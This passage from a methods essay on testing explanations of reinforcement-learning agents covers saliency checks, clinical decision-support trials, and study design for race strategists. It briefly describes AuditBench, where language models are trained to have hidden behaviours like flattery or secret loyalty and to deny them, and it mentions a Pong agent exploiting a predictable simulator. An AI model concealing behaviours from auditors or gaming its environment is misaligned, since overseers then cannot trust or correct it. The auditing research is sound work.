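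The calculation assumes that the expert's probabilities are accurate. If 30% of the claims she rates at 10% turn out to be true, a reported claim of this kind is 79% likely to be true, not 50%. Once researchers have settled enough claims, they can use her recorded beliefs to estimate how often the ones she rates at 10% are true. The second check must also have different sources of error from the first, because running the same tool again would mostly repeat its mistakes.

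A surprising claim about racing may be wrong because the explanation misdescribes the agent, because the agent's behaviour doesn't work in real races, or because the agent has found a trick that works only in its simulator. It makes sense to check the description of the agent first, because this takes little effort and none of the experts' time.

### Is it true of the agent?

The most direct check is to change the factor given in the explanation and watch what the agent does. Researchers have often skipped this check. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 published claims about game-playing agents that relied on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influence an agent. Only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

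Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims of their own. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and can do well by opening a tunnel through the wall. A saliency map highlighted the area around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But when the researchers moved the tunnel sideways, the strong highlight did not reliably move with it. The agent's response seemed to depend on where the tunnel was, so the claim that it aims at tunnels was at best too general.

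Their other tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The agent appeared to pay more attention to enemies when they came close, as any player would expect, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial relationship, and moving the enemies nearer or further away made almost no difference to the map. The maps also highlighted the score displayed on the screen, which seems useless for deciding where to go. But when the researchers altered the score, the agent played worse and often died early. So the expected explanation was false and the surprising one was at least partly right, although watching the score wouldn't make anyone a better player.

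The saliency maps looked much the same however the researchers altered the score, even though the damage to the agent's play varied. Researchers should therefore check how a change affects the agent's actions and results, as well as whether it changes the explanation.

An explanation can look sensible and still miss what an agent relies on. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained Pong agents that scored well and had reasonable-looking importance maps. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible, the agents could no longer catch the ball. The opponent in Pong always follows the ball, so an agent can use the opponent's paddle to locate it. The researchers also built agents that choose actions based on concepts people can read, such as the distance between two objects. This let them remove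 the opponent's position from the inputs so that the agents had to rely on the ball.

A researcher could test the surrogate tree's threshold of 4.56 seconds by varying the gap to the car ahead from two seconds to seven and recording when the Formula One agent stops. Changing the gap directly in the agent's inputs could create impossible races, for example by moving the car ahead without changing the distance to the leader. It is safer to move the cars in the simulator and let it recalculate all 14 inputs. Even then, the change may affect something else that matters, such as how much traffic the driver would meet after a stop. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention.

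Some explanations are too broad to test by changing one factor. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing the faithfulness of a language model's explanations of its own answers by checking whether they help an observer predict what the model will do in related cases. The same test would work for an agent, as long as the new cases include enough stops.

### Randomising the agent's weights

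Researchers can also check whether an explanation method responds to what the agent learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps from trained image classifiers before and after replacing the networks' weights with random ones, which destroyed what the networks had learned. In another test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks memorised the training images but could only guess the labels of new ones.

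Simple gradient maps, which show how much a small change to each pixel would affect the output, changed substantially in both tests. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed when the weights became random. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the classifier. A map like this can look convincing because it outlines the object a person would look at anyway.

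Later work has made the test harder to interpret. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that if a picture contains only a handwritten digit, trained and random networks may both reasonably highlight the digit. They designed tasks in which the two networks should highlight different things, such as deciding which shape someone had added to the picture. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these tasks. They conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between the many available methods.

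*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found that random noise scores extremely well on the randomisation test, because one random pattern rarely resembles the next. A faithful map may also stay partly the same, because if researchers randomise only the later layers and the earlier ones ignore the background, the background remains irrelevant. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of the images to see which mattered to the network, Guided Backpropagation did better than the gradient methods that had beaten it in the randomisation test.

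So the test shouldn't be used to rank methods, but it can still provide a useful warning. If a chart puts lap number first for both the trained Formula One agent and several copies with random weights, its ranking probably reflects little of what the agent learned. A chart that differs between the trained agent and the random copies may still be wrong about any particular decision.

### Planting a known quirk

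Nobody knows everything an ordinary agent has learned, so it is hard to measure how often an explanation tool is right. Researchers can instead train an agent to have an unusual habit and check whether the tool reveals it.

The largest example, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), uses 56 language models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. The models were also trained not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model, with or without an additional tool, and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

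With ordinary conversation alone, at least one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which generated many varied pieces of text for the model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced accurate evidence that the investigator didn't use or couldn't separate from noise, so testing a tool on its own can overstate how much it helps an investigator. The investigator was not a human expert, and conversation is very different from choosing pit stops.

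The planted habit also needs checking. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a preregistered test of 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its planted habit in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, so a tool that finds nothing in one of the other six may be correct.

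For race strategy, researchers could reward a copy of the agent for stopping whenever the car behind is within two seconds. They would confirm that it does so, then produce explanations for this copy and for several normal ones. The probability calculation needs the share of agents trained to have the habit in which the tool reports it, and the share of normal agents in which the tool wrongly reports it. AuditBench's main score gives only roughly the first rate, because an attempt with nine wrong guesses can still count as a success.

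### Is it true of the world?

Once researchers know that the agent behaves as described, they need evidence that the behaviour works. The quickest source is repeated runs in a simulator, preferably one the agent did not train in. Real outcomes not used to train the agent are stronger evidence, especially if researchers write down their predictions first.

A strategist can test part of a claim without trying the full strategy in a race. Suppose the agent chooses a second set of soft tyres because it predicts they will stay fast for 15 laps. The team can estimate how much time the softs should lose by the tenth lap if that is right, then compare the estimate with what happens at the next race. If the tyres fade much sooner, that is evidence against the claim.

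In medicine, researchers often use the records of past patients to estimate how well an agent would have done. The agent never treated these patients, so researchers must rely on cases where doctors happened to make similar choices. Such cases become scarcer as the number of decisions grows. If doctors choose the agent's action one time in five, only one patient in 3,125 will have received its choice five times in a row.

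In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) made such an estimate for the AI Clinician, the sepsis agent that recommends fluid and vasopressors. They valued its policy at 99.5 points and the doctors' policy at 0. As they acknowledge, the estimate depends directly on the reward they designed, which was based on survival after 90 days. When they added penalties for hazardous treatment and retrained the agent, the new policy scored 90, partly because the scoring was harsher.

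Records also leave out some of the doctors' reasons. In 53.7% of the recorded moments when blood pressure was very low, doctors gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid. Festor and colleagues classed this as hazardous, but it was more common in patients whose organs were working better. They suggest that the doctors may have decided to tolerate low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If the data don't capture such judgements, differences between patients can make the agent's treatment look better than it is.

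A prospective trial, which assigns the treatment and then observes what happens, avoids most of these problems. Good results on old records are no substitute for such a trial. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) mentions an alert system for kidney injury that performed well on past data but worsened outcomes in real use.

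### Did the agent exploit a flaw?

An agent can find a strategy that earns high rewards only because of quirks in its simulator. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), a Pong agent beat the computer opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. The researchers first thought that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top, which a human player could copy. But a saliency map showed that the agent attended to little except its own paddle while the ball approached. They concluded that it was exploiting the game's completely predictable movements.

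This conclusion also came from a saliency map, so it needs its own test. Researchers could make the opponent's movements slightly random. If the winning shot stopped working, people who play against human opponents would learn little from it.

The same approach works for race strategy. Researchers can make soft tyres wear out 10% faster in the simulator, vary the time lost in the pit lane, and see whether the agent's choice still produces a better finish. If a small, realistic change removes the advantage, strategists shouldn't rely on it. They should be even more suspicious if the advantage depends on something that never happens in real races. Passing these tests can't rule out errors that every version of the simulator shares.

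To check the reward, researchers can change a debatable part of it and retrain the agent. With the Formula One agent, they could give a little credit for each place below tenth. When Festor and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician with a 30-point penalty for hazardous decisions, a size they chose by trial and error, it recommended low doses of vasopressor more often. Doctors who read an explanation of that preference would learn something about the penalty as well as about sepsis.

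### Doctors given safe and unsafe advice

These checks can't cover every recommendation, so experts also need to catch bad advice as it arrives. In the 2025 study, Festor and colleagues tested whether 38 intensive care doctors could do this in a simulated ward, where a mannequin was the patient and a researcher played the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis and chose doses before and after seeing advice that was presented as an AI's but invented by the researchers. The advice was safe for four patients and unsafe for the other two, with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

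Every recommendation came with four explanations: how much better the AI rated its choice than the alternatives, how it predicted the risk of death would change, which five inputs mattered most, and which three past cases influenced it most. The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop a machine from giving the recommended treatment automatically.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones (21% to 37%). The 92% rejection rate for unsafe advice in the paper's summary also counts doctors who did not stop it but asked for a senior opinion. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse then tried to change the doctor's mind, and two junior doctors agreed to let an unsafe treatment go ahead.

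*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 doctors looked. This appears to be the same experiment, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation. The doctors' eyes settled on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For each explanation, the averages were 94 and 75. The study found no clear increase in attention to the explanations, but it had too few doctors to detect one reliably, and the figures are consistent with a real increase of about a quarter.

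The experiment can't show whether the explanations helped, because every doctor saw them. The explanations were identical for the safe and unsafe versions of each patient's advice, so they couldn't help a doctor tell the two apart. The high rejection rate probably came from the doctors' medical knowledge. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest a design with six groups, which would combine safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none. They also cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants, in which explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations.

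### Telling a better action from a harmful one

Most specialists would consider the unsafe doses inappropriate. A doctor who rejected everything unusual would therefore have caught all of them, but would also have rejected any treatment that was better than current practice. Festor and colleagues call a version of this problem the "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which an AI may give better advice than doctors on average but sometimes be wrong, and doctors can't tell when it is wrong.

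A trial that addresses this needs sound but unfamiliar advice, as well as familiar advice and harmful advice. As with sound and faulty agents, researchers would check whether an explanation increases acceptance of the sound advice more than acceptance of the harmful advice. Sepsis is a poor subject because nobody knows for certain which unfamiliar doses are better. Chess puzzles and the kitchen game are easier to use because researchers can calculate good answers that people resist.

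Experts can begin by ruling out clear dangers. Festor and colleagues did this in 2022 with four hazards, including giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The original AI Clinician chose hazardous treatments 20,079 times in 984,269 recorded moments, compared with 21,489 times for the doctors. Experts can use a list like this to reject an action, but not to show that an unfamiliar one is better, because the list contains only what they already believe.

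An explanation is easier to check if it predicts something the expert will soon see. If an agent recommends a pit stop on lap 14 because the driver will rejoin on a clear stretch of track, a race strategist can see within a lap whether he did. If he comes out behind three slower cars, the reason was wrong, even if a lucky safety car later gives him a good finish. Without that reason, the strategist could judge the recommendation only by the driver's final position.

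How much evidence she needs depends on what she could lose. With two places to gain and six to lose, as in the assurance example, she should try an unfamiliar stop only if it is more than 75% likely to work. One report from the tool raises a claim she rated at 10% to 50%, which is still too low, and a second independent check raises it to 90%. She could also try the idea first where a mistake would do little harm, such as in a practice session or with a car that has no realistic chance of scoring points.

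## Plan a study with few experts and interpret a null result

Most of these tests need experts, who are scarce and busy, so researchers often recruit other people. A review of studies on saliency maps, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), found that at least 61.8% used laypeople and only 8.8% used domain experts. According to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), many papers that tested explanations on people recruited college students, and several had only two or three experts.

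A study of whether experts learn anything new from explanations can't substitute students for them. Students may learn a lot from an explanation that contains nothing new to strategists, and they may not know enough to use one that a strategist would find valuable.

### Who counts as an expert

Even professionals in the right field can differ in how much an explanation could help them. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues compared 106 radiologists with 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Everyone diagnosed chest X-rays using written findings and a suggested diagnosis. On half of the X-rays, arrows also marked the area on which the suggested diagnosis was based. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists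 (p = 0.120).

The two groups' gains from the arrows are similar, so these results don't show that the arrows helped only the non-radiologists. A rough calculation from the p-values suggests that the gains differ by about 2 points, with a 95% interval from −5 to 9. Gaube and colleagues did not report a test of this difference. The radiologists also had less room to improve, since they were right 94.6% of the time when they saw arrows and believed the advice came from an AI.

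The suggested diagnosis was always correct, and the researchers counted an answer as accurate if the doctor agreed with it. A doctor who accepted everything without looking would have scored 100%. The arrows may have helped doctors see the problem, or just made them more willing to agree.

Specialists can also be just as vulnerable to bad advice. Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, asked ten lung cancer specialists and ten other doctors to predict how patients would respond to immunotherapy. The doctors answered alone, then again with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations. Both groups got better at identifying patients who would benefit, but the specialists followed 72.2% of the model's incorrect suggestions and the other doctors followed 63.6%. With ten doctors in each group, this difference could easily be due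 to chance. No doctor saw the predictions without explanations, so the study can't show what the explanations contributed.

For these studies, an expert is someone who regularly makes the kind of decision being explained. Years in the profession aren't enough, since the non-radiologists in the X-ray study had a median of seven years' experience. For pit stops, researchers could recruit only people who have called stops in real races within the past two seasons, and exclude anyone who helped build the agent. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends reporting participants' knowledge of AI and data analysis as well as of the domain.

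Students and online workers can still help test the materials. In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022), Cruz, Young and colleagues showed 228 online workers what a robot had done and asked them to rate an explanation. The workers gave higher ratings to explanations that stated the chance of success, such as "65.6% probability of reaching the green position", than to those that stated a Q-value. Such ratings can help researchers choose the wording, but they can't show that an explanation would improve anyone's performance, because the workers didn't do the task themselves.

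*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) describes how hard it was to recruit professionals who mark arousals, brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. Many declined, mostly because they feared that AI would take their jobs or that they would give away expert knowledge. Eight took part, for €300 each. Race strategists may be even more reluctant, because a rival team could profit from knowing what they believe about tyres. Researchers can offer to keep each team's answers confidential and publish only combined results.

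### What 240 decisions are worth

Suppose twelve strategists agree to take part. Six see the agent's explanation, six see an agent-blind one, and each decides 20 cases. The study produces 240 decisions, but they are not 240 independent pieces of evidence, because a strategist who is good at one case tends to be good at the others. To allow for this, researchers divide the number of decisions by the design effect:

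design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per expert and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same expert. With 20 cases and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the 240 decisions count as about 83, or 41 in each group. If both groups are right about 60% of the time, the 95% interval for the difference between them is

±1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 41.4) = ±21 percentage points

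If the groups scored the same, the explanation could still have made strategists much better or much worse. Correcting for having only six people in each group would widen the interval to about 24 points either way.

Narrowing the confidence interval to 5 percentage points either way takes about 740 independent decisions per group. That requires 107 strategists in each group, with 20 cases each. To fill both groups, researchers would need about 21 strategists from each of the ten teams that raced in 2023.

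Adding experts helps more than adding cases. If the correlation between an expert's decisions is 0.1, each expert counts as at most ten independent decisions (1/ρ), however many cases she does. Twelve strategists with unlimited cases would give an interval of ±18 points, while 24 strategists with 20 cases each would give ±15 points.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, but the X-ray study suggests that it is reasonable. In its model of accuracy, about 12% of the variation not explained by the measured factors came from differences between doctors, and about 22% came from differences between X-rays. These shares are on the model's log-odds scale, so they are only a rough guide.

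Researchers can detect a large effect with far fewer people. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 factory workers at Siemens each inspected 200 images for faulty electronics. Every worker saw an AI's quality score, and some also saw a heatmap of the suspected fault. Accuracy, with faulty and faultless products weighted equally, was 96.3% with the heatmap and 88.6% without it. Even with so few workers, the 95% interval for the gain was roughly 3 to 12 percentage points.

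In a second experiment by Senoner and colleagues, with 113 radiologists, heatmaps raised accuracy by 4.7 points. In both experiments, explanations improved professionals' decisions beyond the effect of the AI's score. But the workers in the first experiment already knew what a faulty product looked like, and the heatmaps may only have shown them where to look. The radiologists with heatmaps also overruled only 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without.

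### Comparing each expert with herself

Researchers can remove the effect of differences in skill by comparing each strategist's decisions with and without the explanation. In a crossover trial, half of the participants get the explanation first and the other half get it second. If the same twelve strategists decided ten cases with the explanation and ten without, the interval would shrink from ±21 points to about ±12, provided the explanation helped them all to a similar degree.

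The cases must also rotate across conditions. Kraft and colleagues randomised the order of conditions but always paired each condition with the same recording. They report a median improvement of about 30% from making the AI transparent, with explanations and confidence scores, when it served as a final check on the professionals' own work. But everyone did the transparent check on one patient's recording and the non-transparent check on another's. The AI had found 95% of the arousals in the first recording and 85% in the second. The researchers adjusted for the AI's accuracy, but that cannot remove every difference between the two patients.

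As with randomised cases, anything the explanation teaches carries over to later decisions made without it. This could realistically happen. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) found that people who saw an AI's explanations without its recommendations learned more than people who got minimal feedback, and replicated the result with 270 participants.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports a crossover study in which 128 people rated how well they understood charts about AI models, with and without a written explanation. The explanations raised ratings by 0.455 points on a five-point scale for people who saw them second, but by 0.247 for people who saw them first. Those who saw them first may have remembered the explanations when they later rated the charts alone. Practice could produce the same pattern, since it raises whichever ratings come later.

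Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show how carry-over distorts the average of the two halves:

expected result = τ + δ/2

Here τ is the true effect, and δ is the carry-over from starting without the explanation minus the carry-over from starting with it. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 10 points, and strategists who see it first keep all 10 points afterwards. The groups then differ by 10 points in the first half and not at all in the second, so the average measured benefit is 5 points, half the true effect, because the strategists retained everything they learned.

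Researchers often test for carry-over and combine the halves if they find nothing significant. Liu and Zhang show that this test usually has less power than the test for the effect itself. When they added artificial carry-over to data from about 450 people, the test failed to detect it, even though it was nearly three-quarters as large as the effect under study.

The first half is still a valid comparison between two groups, but it loses the extra precision. If an explanation might teach something, it's better to randomise which claims each strategist studies, as suggested for the chess concepts. Carry-over then matters only if learning about one claim helps with another.

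### Fix the analysis in advance

With repeated cases, the analysis has to allow for differences between experts and between cases. A mixed-effects model does this by giving each expert and each case its own adjustment:

log-odds of a correct decision = α + β × explanation + expert + case

The effect of the explanation is β. Gaube and colleagues used a model of this kind. The case adjustment matters because the 20 race situations are only a sample of those a strategist will meet. If the explanation helps a lot in two of them and not at all in the rest, adding strategists won't show how well it would work in other situations. Ideally the model also lets β vary between experts and cases, though twelve experts may be too few to estimate that variation.

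A simpler test, which Kraft and colleagues used, needs only each expert's score with the explanation minus her score without it. If the explanation has no effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. Researchers list every possible combination of signs, 4,096 for twelve experts, and the p-value is the share of combinations that give an average at least as extreme as the real one. With five experts, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, so even if all five improved, the result would miss the usual threshold of 0.05.

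Prelaj and colleagues used McNemar's test, which does not account for their 200 assessments coming from only 20 doctors. The reported rise in accuracy from 57% to 65% (p = 0.043) is therefore less certain than it looks. The doctors also had a second chance to think about each patient, which might have improved their accuracy even without AI.

Researchers should preregister the study, which means publishing the plan before they collect data. Otherwise they can try several outcomes and report the best one. With ten unrelated outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 40%. The plan should include the main outcome, the number of experts, the reasons for excluding anyone, and what the researchers will do if recruitment falls short. Gaube and colleagues wanted 128 doctors in each group but recruited fewer.

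### "No significant difference" does not mean restatement

Suppose strategists do about equally well with the agent's explanation and the agent-blind one, and the p-value is 0.6. The agent's explanation may have only restated what strategists knew, but the result could have other causes. The study may have been too small to detect a useful gain, or the strategists may have ignored the explanation. The explanation could also have been new to them but irrelevant to the cases, or have helped in some cases and misled them in others.

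To show that a difference is negligible, researchers must say beforehand how large a difference would matter. They can ask the team how much better its decisions would have to be to justify the time spent reading explanations. They can then check the answer against the complementary value defined by Guo and colleagues. If even ideal use of the explanation could add only three points, the explanation could not reach a threshold of five.

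An equivalence test then starts from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as this threshold, and asks whether the data rule that out. In practice, researchers calculate a 90% interval and check whether all of it lies within the threshold on both sides of zero. They use 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. With a threshold of five points, some possible results are:

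| Difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 6 to 10 | A worthwhile gain |
| 2 points | 1 to 3 | A real gain, but too small to matter |
| 0 points | −3 to 3 | No difference that matters |
| 0 points | −18 to 18 | Unknown |

The last row shows the result of a study with twelve strategists in two groups, which could never pass this test. Even with 107 strategists in each group, two equally good explanations would pass only about a quarter of the time, because the observed difference must be less than one point. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 240 strategists per group.

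A small study can more easily use the beliefs recorded at the start than the trial results to show that a claim restates what experts already believed. If all twelve strategists gave a claim at least a 90% chance of being true, both of racing and of the agent, then the claim told those twelve very little, whatever happened in the trial. The 95% interval for the share of similar strategists who would have answered the same way is 74% to 100%.

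### When a trial is out of reach

If only three or four experts are available, interviews and think-aloud sessions are a better use of their time than a trial. An expert can say what she expects the agent to do, restate the explanation in her own words and point out what seems wrong. *Transferable XAI* (2026) used sessions like these to learn how people interpreted explanations before measuring the effects in a larger experiment.

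Sessions with a few people usually reveal common problems but often miss rarer ones. If a proportion p of strategists would misread a chart, the chance that at least one of n strategists does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With five strategists, that chance is 83% if three in ten would misread the chart, but 41% if only one in ten would. So five sessions without a misreading are weak evidence that the chart is clear.

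A single expert can also disprove a sweeping claim. If a strategist describes the agent's rule before anyone shows it to her, the developers can't say that the rule is unknown in racing. If another strategist gave the rule a 10% chance beforehand and is surprised by it, the rule was new to at least one person. Neither session can show how much the explanation improves decisions. Thinking aloud may make people more careful than they would be in a race, and experts may be polite to developers who are in the room.

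### A protocol for race strategists

The following plan is hypothetical. It assumes that twelve strategists can each spare about four hours, spread over three sessions.

1. **Claims.** Researchers look for situations where the Formula One agent would act differently from strategists. They choose six claims that hold for the agent and lead to better finishes in a simulator it did not train in. They add three claims about a deliberately faulty copy of the agent, which describe the copy accurately but are bad racing advice. The nine claims should overlap as little as possible.
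2. **Prior beliefs.** Each strategist answers the open question, decides 18 cases unaided (two for each claim), and then gives her probabilities for the nine claims and nine invented ones, both for racing and for the agent.
3. **Groups.** Each strategist sees three claims in the form of recommendations alone, three with agent-blind explanations and three with the agent's explanations. Each set of three includes one faulty claim. The researchers rotate the sets so that four strategists see each claim in each form. They warn everyone that some of the advice is bad.
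4. **Cases.** Each strategist decides two new cases per claim with this help, and two more later that day without it. One of the later two is a look-alike with a different answer. The researchers then reveal which claims were faulty, so that nobody uses them in a real race. Three weeks later, they test the six sound claims again on 12 new cases, for a total of 66 decisions.
5. **Outcomes.** The main outcome is how many places each choice loses compared with the best option, averaged over many runs in the independent simulator. The main comparison is between the agent's explanations and the agent-blind ones on the sound claims. The researchers also report results without help, acceptance of faulty advice and changes in belief.
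6. **Analysis.** The researchers preregister the plan, including a smallest worthwhile gain of 0.1 places per decision. They calculate one difference per strategist, apply the sign test and compare the 90% interval with that threshold. A mixed-effects model with terms for strategist and case serves as a second analysis.

Suppose a pilot suggests that these differences have a standard deviation of 0.4 places. With twelve strategists, the 90% interval will then extend about 0.2 places either way, which is too wide to show that the two kinds of explanation are equivalent. The researchers should state in the plan that showing equivalence would take about 140 strategists. With twelve, they could still detect a gain of half a place, and the recorded beliefs would show which claims the strategists already held.

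They can then use the table below to interpret the results:

| Interpretation | Beliefs beforehand | Decisions with the agent's explanation | New cases without it | Is the claim true of racing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Strategists believed the claim and expected it of the agent | No worthwhile gain over the agent-blind explanation | No worthwhile gain | Usually |
| Assurance | Strategists believed the claim but doubted that the agent followed it | They accept more sound advice without accepting more faulty advice | No gain expected | Yes |
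| Useful but not learned | Any | Worthwhile gain over the agent-blind explanation | The gain disappears | Yes |
| New understanding | Strategists doubted the claim or had not thought of it | Usually a worthwhile gain | The gain lasts, and strategists get the look-alike cases right | Yes |
| Persuasive error | Usually doubt | Strategists move towards the agent's choice, but their finishes get worse | The mistake may persist | No |
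| Undecided | Any | The interval includes both zero and a worthwhile gain | The interval is equally wide | Any |

Because strategists' beliefs differ, a claim may restate what nine of the twelve already believe and be new to the other three. An average over all twelve would probably show no significant gain, even if those three had learned something that would change their race decisions.
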